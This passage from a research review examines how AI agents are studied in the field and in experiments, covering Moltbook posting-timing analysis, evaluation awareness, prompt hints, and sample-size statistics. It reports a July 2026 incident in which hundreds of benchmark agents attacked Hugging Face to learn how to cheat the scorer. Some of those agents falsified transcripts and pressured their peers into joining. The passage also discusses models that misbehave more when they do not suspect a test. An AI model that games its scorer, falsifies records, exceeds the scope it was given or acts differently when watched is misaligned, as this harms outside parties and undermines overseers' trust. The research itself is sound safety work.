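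The security breach that took Moltbook offline could distort the scores further. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.4. This otherwise regular agent looks human-influenced unless the researcher removes the outage from the calculation.

Li uses the outage as the main evidence for the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect them. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of autonomous accounts between 3 and 6 February to scheduled agents returning before people did. The long gap in posting might produce both patterns.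 Accounts that returned early had often posted before the outage, so their full records would include the gap, while scores for 3 to 6 February alone would not.

Li found no association between the timing of posts and either promotional wording or the owners' profiles, and acknowledges having no posts of known origin. The method can still identify accounts that post at regular intervals, but the 54.8 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of human influence.

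Li also traced six topics that had attracted press attention to the first account that posted about each.

| Topic | First account's timing | Drop in share after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
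| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the viral stories began with a clearly autonomous account, so Li concludes that people drove them. But only four of the accounts that started the stories have a timing score, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The drops in mentions of particular subjects are also ambiguous. Mentions of "my human" fell more than mentions of consciousness, although Li attributes the phrase to topics that Moltbook suggested to agents. Some subjects may have lost their novelty.

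People can also shape posts without prompting each one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts every four hours about its owner's favourite cryptocurrency is automated, but its opinions come mostly from its owner. Researchers therefore need to establish separately what triggered a post and where its content came from. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no people take part. That assumption is unsafe because 404 Media found that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent.

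### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, so investigators had to reconstruct their unplanned interaction from records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

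About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. To check the fuller set, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

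The records were not entirely trustworthy, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. It ran about 5 per cent of the agents, and an unreleased research model ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

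### How the agents influenced one another

The investigators traced influence by matching each message's author with the agents that read it, then checking the readers' reasoning. This sometimes let them distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. Later, a third agent inspected a mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. Counting mailboxes would not have shown which agents had copied the idea.

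The agents also divided up work. One coordinator sent an estimated 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, occasionally under pressure from recruiters. The group's rules for objecting to a plan worked unevenly. One agent dropped a plan to email a stranger after another agent vetoed it, but a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

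Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out a selection effect that may explain some of this apparently strong peer influence. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 533 were an unusual minority.

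The agents' stated reasons suggest several kinds of influence. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both its peers' example and its impossible task, and the transcript can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

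Wijk and colleagues do not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which makes the decline in activity hard to interpret. They believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have, but they could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. They did not investigate whether training had taught the agents to defer to one another, though Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks such training played an important role. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, so the investigators could not rerun it under different conditions.

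### Turning field patterns into tests

A researcher who sees a pattern among agents in use can recreate its main features in an experiment and vary them one at a time. Anthropic's experiment with three agents on incompatible tasks began with such an observation. It can estimate how often each model ends this kind of conflict peacefully, but not how often the conflict arises in use, because the researchers created one in every episode.

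The same approach could separate the explanations for the July attack. A researcher could give agents an impossible task in a closed simulation and randomly assign them an empty board, a board with useful information, or a board with the same information plus reports that other agents had joined an attack. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of other agents' example. Giving some agents a solvable task instead would show how much their behaviour depends on being stuck. Sol would be a reasonable first model to test, although it might behave differently from the research model.

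Researchers can also run experiments in the field. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their personality, model and safety instructions. Each agent woke every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in all, and followed the same steps, which included replying to comments on its posts. Agents told to reply to comments would do so more often than agents without that instruction, so Moltbook's low reciprocity may partly reflect what owners told their agents to do.

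Agents like these would also provide the known origins that Li lacked. The researchers could prompt a random half of the agents by hand at irregular times, leave the rest to their schedules, and count how many of each the timing method classified correctly.

### Where field and laboratory findings meet

Both settings show that agents can develop shared practices without a central designer. In the naming game, one letter works as well as another. On the July board, however, agents began messages with "zz", and the investigators think they did so because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. A practical advantage like appearing near the top of the list could lead many agents to the same choice with little social influence, so the board is weaker evidence about arbitrary conventions than it first appears.

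Agents from more than one company have shown unplanned coordination. Anderson describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories.

The July agents shared discoveries freely, but groups in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks failed mainly because agents did not mention facts that only they knew. Explicit requests for help may explain the difference. The July agents saw such requests, while agents in a hidden-profile task don't know that the others lack their information. Adding requests to a hidden-profile task would test this explanation.

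Findings on cooperation also seem to conflict. Shirado and Li found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games, yet some July agents gave up their own chances to help the group. Many of these agents believed they had little left to lose. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", which makes its sacrifice closer to a favour that gave up little than to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The models also differed, so both results may be right.

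The findings conflict more directly on how bad behaviour spreads. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate. Anderson suggests that simulated ideas may spread less readily than those that arise in a real group. The selection effect is another possible explanation, since the July agents may have needed little persuading. Researchers could take messages that agents wrote in July, remove any dangerous content, and show them to agents that had not been trying to cheat.

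Some laboratory findings have no clear counterpart in these field studies. Li's data cannot show whether a committed minority can overturn a convention on Moltbook, because researchers would first need to know which accounts had instructions never to change. Owners could supply this by sharing their agents' configuration files, which would also help researchers work out where the agents' opinions came from.

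## Whether agents recognise the experiment or follow its hints

When a laboratory finding does not appear among deployed agents, the experiment itself may have produced it. Psychologists have long had this worry about human participants, who may adjust their behaviour to fit demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment to what the researcher expects. Agents built on language models receive nearly the whole experiment as text, and their training text often includes accounts of similar experiments.

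Three separate problems can result.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells agents how to behave | A study of confirmation bias instructs its agents to show confirmation bias | Delete the instruction |
| The model recognises a known experiment | An agent choosing its friends and enemies cites the theory the study is testing | Use a game the model has not read about |
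| The model realises that it is in a test | An agent finds evidence of fraud, decides that somebody planted it, and behaves well for that reason | Make the situation look like ordinary use |

A model can recognise a known experiment, suspect that it is being tested, or follow a hint in the prompt, and each can occur without the others. It may recognise the prisoner's dilemma but assume that a student wants help with homework, or suspect a test in a situation that no textbook describes. It can also follow an instruction to be biased without recognising the experiment or suspecting a test. The dispute over the naming game was about whether models recognise a known experiment. The wording effects in two-player games show that a prompt can influence agents even when nobody intended a hint.

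### An audit of simulated societies

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language-model agents simulate the collective behaviour of people. They assessed the studies against six principles, whose initials give the paper its name:

- Profile: agents differ in background or personality.
- Interaction: agents respond to one another, not to a summary that the researcher wrote.
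- Memory: agents keep and update a record of what has happened.
- Minimal control: the prompt contains only what agents need in order to take part.
- Unawareness: agents cannot work out the hypothesis or the design.
- Realism: researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theoretical model.

Eight of the studies had inaccessible software, which left 34. Only three of these met every principle, including *Generative Agents*, the 2023 study of a simulated town. The audit reports that 90.7 per cent of studies broke at least one principle, but 31 out of 34 is 91.2 per cent. The reported figure would fit 39 out of 43, so it may come from an earlier count. Either figure is weak evidence about hints, because a study with flawless prompts fails the audit if it compares its results only with a theory.

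To measure recognition, Zhou and colleagues gave the prompts from all 34 studies to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models correctly identified the experiment in 47.6 per cent of cases, and all five recognised a study of conformity. But the researchers had told the models to work out the experimental design and name the social phenomenon under study, which revealed that the prompts came from an experiment. Without that instruction, models taking part in the experiments may have recognised them much less often.

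The same five models also checked the prompts for instructions that steered agents towards the expected result, and flagged 65.3 per cent of the prompts. This figure is probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues report that the models often objected to personality descriptions, which their instructions said were acceptable. When the researchers coded the 34 studies themselves, they found steering in 16 (47 per cent).

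### Five experiments run again

Zhou and colleagues then reproduced five of the experiments and compared each with a version that followed their principles more closely.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents that believed the news fell from 56.11% to 32.78% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Messages drifted from the original faster |
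| Social balance | Replaced stated relationships with conversation, and added personalities | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Herd effect | Replaced a tally of others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Network growth | Replaced friend counts with conversation, and added personalities | Friendships fitted the expected pattern better |

The fake-news experiment is the cleanest test. Thirty GPT-3.5 agents talked in pairs over 20 rounds, and two of them began with a false story. The original prompt said that people often show confirmation bias and that the agent should "demonstrate a similar tendency". Zhou and colleagues removed this instruction and kept everything else the same, so the drop of 23 points is good evidence of its effect. The gap remained when they reworded the prompts slightly. But about a third of the agents still believed the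 story without the instruction, so the instruction caused only part of the spread.

In the telephone game, each agent passes a message to the next. The original study examined how messages become distorted, but agents were prompted to relay them "as accurately as possible". That instruction discourages distortion, so it cannot have caused it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, distortion increased. Removing it also changed the task, since an agent told only to relay a message may reasonably summarise or embellish it.

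### Why balanced friendships became rarer

The experiment on social balance tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider. A group of three is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version, which the experiment also allows, counts a group of three mutual enemies as balanced too. In the original experiment, each agent learned how every member felt about the others and then decided whether to change its own attitudes. In the redesigned version, the agents had personalities, described their attitudes in ordinary language, and had to infer the others' relationships from five rounds of conversation.

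Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original agents were acting out a theory they had recognised. Some direct evidence supports this, as those agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. But the redesigned experiment also left out information that agents need to produce balance. An agent cannot side with its friend against the friend's enemy without knowing who the enemy is, so balance would become rarer even if recognition had no effect.

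The researchers also introduced the changes in stages. Letting agents describe their attitudes in their own words made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 points, and the step meant to keep agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26. The paper calls these versions "incremental", so the 26-point drop may include the 14-point one. Either way, we can't tell whether the larger drop occurred because agents no longer recognised the theory or because they had less information, since the step that hid the theory also replaced the stated relationships with conversation. The effect of personality may not involve recognition either, since a quarrelsome agent may stay hostile whether or not it recognises the theory.

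The original version's figure of 60.7 per cent balanced groups is also weaker evidence of balance than it looks, because agents could produce a similar figure without considering third parties. Suppose agents only return one another's feelings, so that each pair are either mutual friends or mutual enemies. The three pairs in a group can then form eight patterns, five of which count as balanced. If every pattern were equally likely, 62.5 per cent of groups would be balanced.

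A fairer test of recognition would present the same information in a different form. The agents could represent three companies that either share data or refuse to, and each agent could see all the arrangements. If about 60 per cent of groups still became balanced, agents would not need to recognise Heider's theory to produce the result. If far fewer did, even though the agents understood the arrangements, recognition would be a more likely cause.

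### What the other redesigns changed

The herd-effect experiment has a similar problem. In the original, an agent built on GPT-4o mini answered a question and then read how many other agents had chosen a different option. In the redesign, it discussed the question for five rounds with agents instructed to favour that option. It changed its answer less often in the redesign, but this may be because it had to work out who held which view instead of reading a count. It also heard the other agents' reasons, which may have been unconvincing. Asking the agent afterwards how many of the others had disagreed with it would show whether it knew how large the majority was.

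In the network experiment, the redesign made the original finding stronger. Three hundred agents joined a network one at a time, and each chose up to three friends. In the original, by De Marzo and colleagues, newcomers saw how many friends each agent had and tended to choose popular ones, which produces a few agents with very many friends. Zhou and colleagues hid the counts and had each newcomer talk to every existing member. The result was closer to the pattern in Twitter data, and a straight line fitted it better on a logarithmic plot (an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.56 in the original, where 1 is a perfect fit).

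The pattern survived, but its cause may have changed. Newcomers who cannot see how popular other agents are cannot follow popularity directly, but they may all like the same friendly personalities. Zhou and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they call the redesigned network "authentic social behavior". Agents choosing the most agreeable conversation partner could produce the same uneven distribution as agents following a crowd.

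The paper claims that reported group behaviour often vanishes or reverses once a study follows the six principles. The reproductions support a narrower claim, that results can depend heavily on a single instruction or on how agents receive information. Zhou and colleagues regard simple simulations as valuable for studying mechanisms and consider the principles necessary only when researchers make claims about people. In their view, findings from simulations that break the principles should be described as the behaviour of particular models.

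Hints are a problem even for researchers who study AI agents for their own sake, because researchers can't tell from a bias that an agent shows when told to whether it would show that bias unprompted.

### Varying the name and the content separately

A researcher can measure the effect of recognition by varying how recognisable the experiment is. For example, in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. An agent can take the same test with scripted partners.

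The researcher varies the prompt and the material independently. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task. The material is either the textbook lines or something with the same structure, such as strings of invented symbols to be matched. The figures below, which are invented, show how often the agent adopts the wrong answer.

| | Textbook lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
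| Experiment not named | 20% | 5% |
| Experiment named | 60% | 45% |

Naming the experiment raises the conformity rate by 40 percentage points with either material, and using the textbook lines raises it by 15 points whether or not the prompt names the experiment. The best estimate of how readily the agent conforms when nothing identifies the study is 5 per cent, from the cell with no name and invented symbols. A researcher who ran only the version with the name and the textbook lines (bottom-left cell) would report that the agent conforms more often than not.

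Neither contrast fully separates recognising the experiment from following its hints. An agent told that it is in a "conformity experiment" may recall Asch's results, or it may take the word "conformity" as an instruction. Giving some agents the wrong name for the experiment would help separate these explanations. If agents conformed less on the line test when told it was a study of independent thinking, they would be responding to the label rather than to the experiment itself.

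The invented material may also be harder, which might give agents good reason to trust the majority. Agents should therefore also answer alone, so that the researcher can compare their error rates. An agent may still recognise the experiment when the name is left out, since several partners all giving the same absurd answer is a strong cue. It may have learned the general idea that participants in such studies go along with the majority, and could apply it to symbols as easily as to lines.

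### Whether models notice a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to manipulate because almost anything odd can prompt it. Researchers measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, asking the model afterwards, or examining its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

These measures can give very different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

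| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests when asked, though it may not have thought about whether it was being tested until then. A researcher who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it was less aware of tests.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the reasoning of six open models with their activations. They looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, at the best layer, this direction ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a real user's message at least 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each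 model's responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested. Activations along this direction barely predicted which responses would mention a test, and in four of the six models they did no better than activations along a random direction.

A model's activations can separate benchmark questions from users' messages without the model believing that it is in a test. The two kinds of prompt differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that style is unlikely to explain the result because they used matched phrases to find the direction, but a probe can still respond to style in new prompts.

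Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know whether a model thought it was in an evaluation. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the symbol § in its reply whenever it thought so, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tested ten probes and two other families of existing methods, and none could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations.

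The symbol works poorly in agentic tasks, which are the closest to interaction experiments. The model printed it 99.7 per cent of the time on a set of ordinary exam questions, but only 0.4 per cent of the time on a set of scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. Since the model had that information in those runs, the absence of the symbol there is not evidence that it failed to notice a test.

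### Whether noticing changes behaviour

Recognising an experiment threatens its result only if it changes what agents do. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports that models took more covert harmful actions when evaluation awareness was removed and fewer when it was added. He also describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious material. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as Hobbhahn would expect if its good behaviour had depended partly on noticing the test.

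But suppressing a feature can have other effects. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated mentions of tests. The model also refused fewer harmful requests, which looks like evidence that awareness of being tested causes refusal.

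But refusals also fell in responses that had never mentioned a test, and the mentions themselves accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop. The neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues kept that contribution and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare. In this model, a large part of the apparent effect of awareness therefore came from accidentally weakening refusal. The same could be true of the result for Sonnet 4.5. The other half of the drop is unexplained, and awareness that the model does not mention could be responsible for some of it.

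Editing a model's reasoning instead of its activations avoids that confusion. According to Donnelly and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or deleting remarks about tests changed how often models acted covertly. A 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open reasoning models and found small effects at most. The two studies used different models and tasks, so awareness may affect covert action but hardly affect ordinary answers. An inserted remark such as "this is a test of honesty" can also act as a hint, because it reveals what counts as success.

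A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it remarked in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it remarked that the user was testing its limits. Similarly, in a bargaining experiment, an agent that suspects a test of negotiating skill might bargain harder, while one that suspects a test of ethics might concede more, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

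*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak connection between a model's ability to detect tests and changes in its behaviour, though it studied those changes in depth in only one model. The evidence shows that recognising a test can change behaviour, but not by how much in a typical interaction experiment. Most of it comes from single models deciding whether to refuse a request, and recognising a test may affect cooperation between agents differently.

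### When awareness biases a comparison

Agents' awareness that they are being tested distorts some results more than others. Suppose a researcher compares how often agents cooperate with partners described as "a person" and with partners described as "an AI agent". Suppose also that agents that suspect a test cooperate 20 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. If 30 per cent of agents suspect a test in both groups, awareness adds six points to each cooperation rate. Both rates are too high, but the difference between them is correct as long as suspicious agents respond to the description in the same way as the rest.

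If 10 per cent of agents suspect a test when the partner is "a person" and 30 per cent do when it is "an AI agent", awareness raises the measured rate by two points in the first case and six in the second. The experiment would then show a four-point difference between the two descriptions even if agents did not care who their partner was. Researchers should therefore check whether the treatment changes how often agents suspect a test.

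Agents' awareness of being tested directly affects an estimate of how often they would sabotage one another in real use, because the estimate has no comparison group to cancel the error. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

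### Remedies and their costs

Neutral prompts are the easiest remedy. Zhou and colleagues screened their own prompts with GPT-4o and discarded any that let it infer the theory or that it judged to be steering the agents. A stronger model might still recognise what GPT-4o missed, so the model under test should also screen the prompts, in separate runs. Removing instructions is a problem when they are part of the task, as in the telephone game. It can also make an experiment less relevant to agents in use, whose owners give them many instructions. A researcher studying how a sales agent behaves should keep the prompt it will have in use.

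Researchers can also get the result they expect by changing the prompt's wording. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. She varied the model, the system prompt, the questions and other details, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Someone who revises a prompt until the expected effect appears may add a hint without noticing. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish the exact prompt, model version and analysis plan before the main experiment, and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. This takes little time, but it doesn't prevent researchers from registering a leading prompt.

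Novel games reduce the chance that a model has read about the experiment. But they have no published human results, so researchers who want to compare agents with people have to recruit people to play them. Researchers who instead disguise a familiar game should also change its payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did with the ultimatum game.

Realistic settings can reduce agents' suspicion that they are being tested, but they require more computation and give researchers less control. In the redesigned network experiment, each of 300 newcomers talked to everyone already present, for a total of 44,850 conversations, whereas the original needed about 300 choices. Realism can also make the event being tested easier to miss. In Anthropic's more realistic audits, some models overlooked the opportunities for misbehaviour.

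*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in agentic scenarios depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness. Researchers might therefore do better to give the agent a task that someone would plausibly assign than to add more emails and file names.

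Inspecting the agents' reasoning takes little effort and can reveal problems that no other check would, such as agents citing Heider. An agent's mention of a test is useful evidence that it suspects one, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it doesn't, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. Discarding runs in which an agent mentions a test can also bias the results. If cautious agents are the most likely to voice suspicion, the remaining runs will overrepresent reckless ones, and if the treatment affects suspicion, the groups will no longer be comparable. Reporting the results with and without those runs shows how much excluding them changes the findings.

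## How many independent observations an experiment yields

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion by overestimating how much data they have, even if agents neither recognise an experiment nor follow hints in it. If 24 agents each make 100 choices in each of ten runs, the experiment produces 24,000 choices. Depending on the claim, those may amount to thousands of independent observations, ten, or only one. The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher counts as one independent observation.

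### Why copies are not separate subjects

Unlike thirty human participants, who bring different histories to an experiment, thirty copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their prompts, their memories and the randomness in generating text. This explains how 18 of the 30 agents that started on Anthropic's fantasy game all named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic light, or a compiler. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

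Copies can act alike because they run on the same model or because they influence one another. The 30 agents probably chose their branch names separately, since they all started at once. If so, their choices are 30 observations of how often this model picks a particular name given this prompt, but they come from only one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same distinction. Repeated answers may be independent draws from one model, but a researcher who treats them as answers from different people will report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

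The simultaneous defection is harder to interpret because those agents had also talked to one another. Treating each defection as a separate observation would probably count one event several times. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its models.

### Matching the count to the claim

| Unit counted | Claim it can support |
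|---|---|
| Choice | How one agent behaved during one run |
| Agent | How behaviour varied within one group |
| Run | How often one model, with one prompt and scaffold, produces an outcome |
| Prompt version | Whether the outcome survives a change of wording |
| Model | What AI agents tend to do |

A pricing run with four sellers and 200 rounds produces 800 prices but only one observation of whether the market ended in collusion.

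Adding observations at one level cannot make up for having too few at a higher level. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but the prompt presented it as prose, a bulleted list or a table. With 30 runs per format, GPT-5.2's cooperation rates under two of the formats differed by 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by about one point. A researcher who used only one format could have run it 1,000 times and measured its cooperation rate precisely without discovering that the format mattered.

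Claims about AI agents in general need to be tested on several models. Suppose a treatment lowers cooperation in all five models that a researcher tests, with 100 runs each. If the treatment were equally likely to raise or lower cooperation in any model, all five would still move in the same direction 1 time in 16. Six models would do so 1 time in 32, so six is the smallest number that can meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. The 500 runs make each model's result more precise, but the sample is still five models.

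The choice of unit can also decide whether a result is statistically significant. When He and colleagues re-analysed Mason and Watts's data on people searching in networks, they estimated that longer paths lowered payoffs. The estimated effect was the same whether they counted each of the 232 games or each of the eight networks as an observation, but the p-value was 0.010 for games and 0.082 for networks. The larger p-value is the better guide to whether path length matters in other networks, because the experiment included only eight path lengths.

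### Effective sample size

Agents that influence one another are worth fewer observations than their number suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would estimate an average equally precisely:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

An experiment with N agents in total and m in each run estimates the average result as precisely as N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent agents would, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same run. If one agent's result has variance σ², the average of a run has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. Averaging over N/m independent runs reduces this to σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/N, which is also the variance of the average of N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent agents. The effective number of observations falls from N when ρ is 0 to N/m, the number of runs, when ρ is 1.

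Ten runs of 24 agents with ρ = 0.8 give 240/(1 + 23 × 0.8), or about 12 independent observations. If half of the agents cooperated, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, compared with 6 points for 240 independent agents. Putting 1,000 agents in each of the ten runs would give only 12.5 independent observations, while 20 runs of 24 agents would give about 25.

Researchers can estimate ρ from how much the average result varies between runs. If each run has 24 independent agents that each cooperate with a probability of one half, the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across runs. A standard deviation of 45 points would imply a ρ of 0.8.

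In a population that has settled on a convention, ρ is 1 by definition, because every agent uses the same name. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the two-letter naming game with 24 agents and ran their baseline version 20 times. Seven runs (35 per cent) settled on the letter M. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95 per cent interval of 18 to 57 per cent, which is compatible with both letters being equally likely. Treating all 480 agents as independent would give about 31 to 39 per cent and wrongly suggest a clear preference for the other letter.

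The correlation can be much lower for other measures. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had groups of eight Qwen3 agents discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Control groups got the same briefings but held no discussion. All agents filled in a short personality questionnaire before and after, and the researchers measured how much their answers changed. Across two conditions and two scenarios, the estimates of ρ ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At ρ = 0.13, 40 agents provide as much information as about 21 independent ones.

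That highest estimate came from agents that never talked to each other and had no other link within a run, so it is probably noise from having only five runs. For agents that did talk, the estimates were −0.08 and 0.03. Zheng and colleagues show that discussion changed the agents' answers by about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 20, but agents that used as many calls to reason alone changed theirs about three-quarters as much. A change in the average also doesn't make agents resemble one another, so the study is weak evidence for the loss of independence named in its title.

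The advice to treat each run as one observation is still sound. The value of ρ depends on what the researcher measures, and a handful of runs is too few to estimate it precisely, but the researcher can analyse run averages without knowing it.

### How alike models are

Recent research measures how similar models' outputs are by comparing either their texts or their mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the responses using software that converts each text to a list of numbers and gives pairs with similar meanings a score close to 1. For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

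These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that gave different ideas in answer to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study shows whether people's responses would be more varied, because neither collected human responses to the same requests.

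Effective sample size depends on how similar the agents' measured behaviour is, not on how similar their text is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with one right and one wrong answer and calculated how strongly their errors correlated. Ten agents built on Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation (ρ) of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This equivalent number hardly changed between 5 and 40 agents, and a simulated market in which the agents traded on their answers was no more accurate than a single agent.

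| Source of the agents' answers | ρ | Effective number of ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (average of four models) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Llama, temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Llama, temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 |

Raising the temperature made the errors less alike. A temperature of 1.5 also cut accuracy from about 70 to 62 per cent, so some of the added variety was new mistakes. The figure for different models assumes ten distinct models, but the researchers tested only four.

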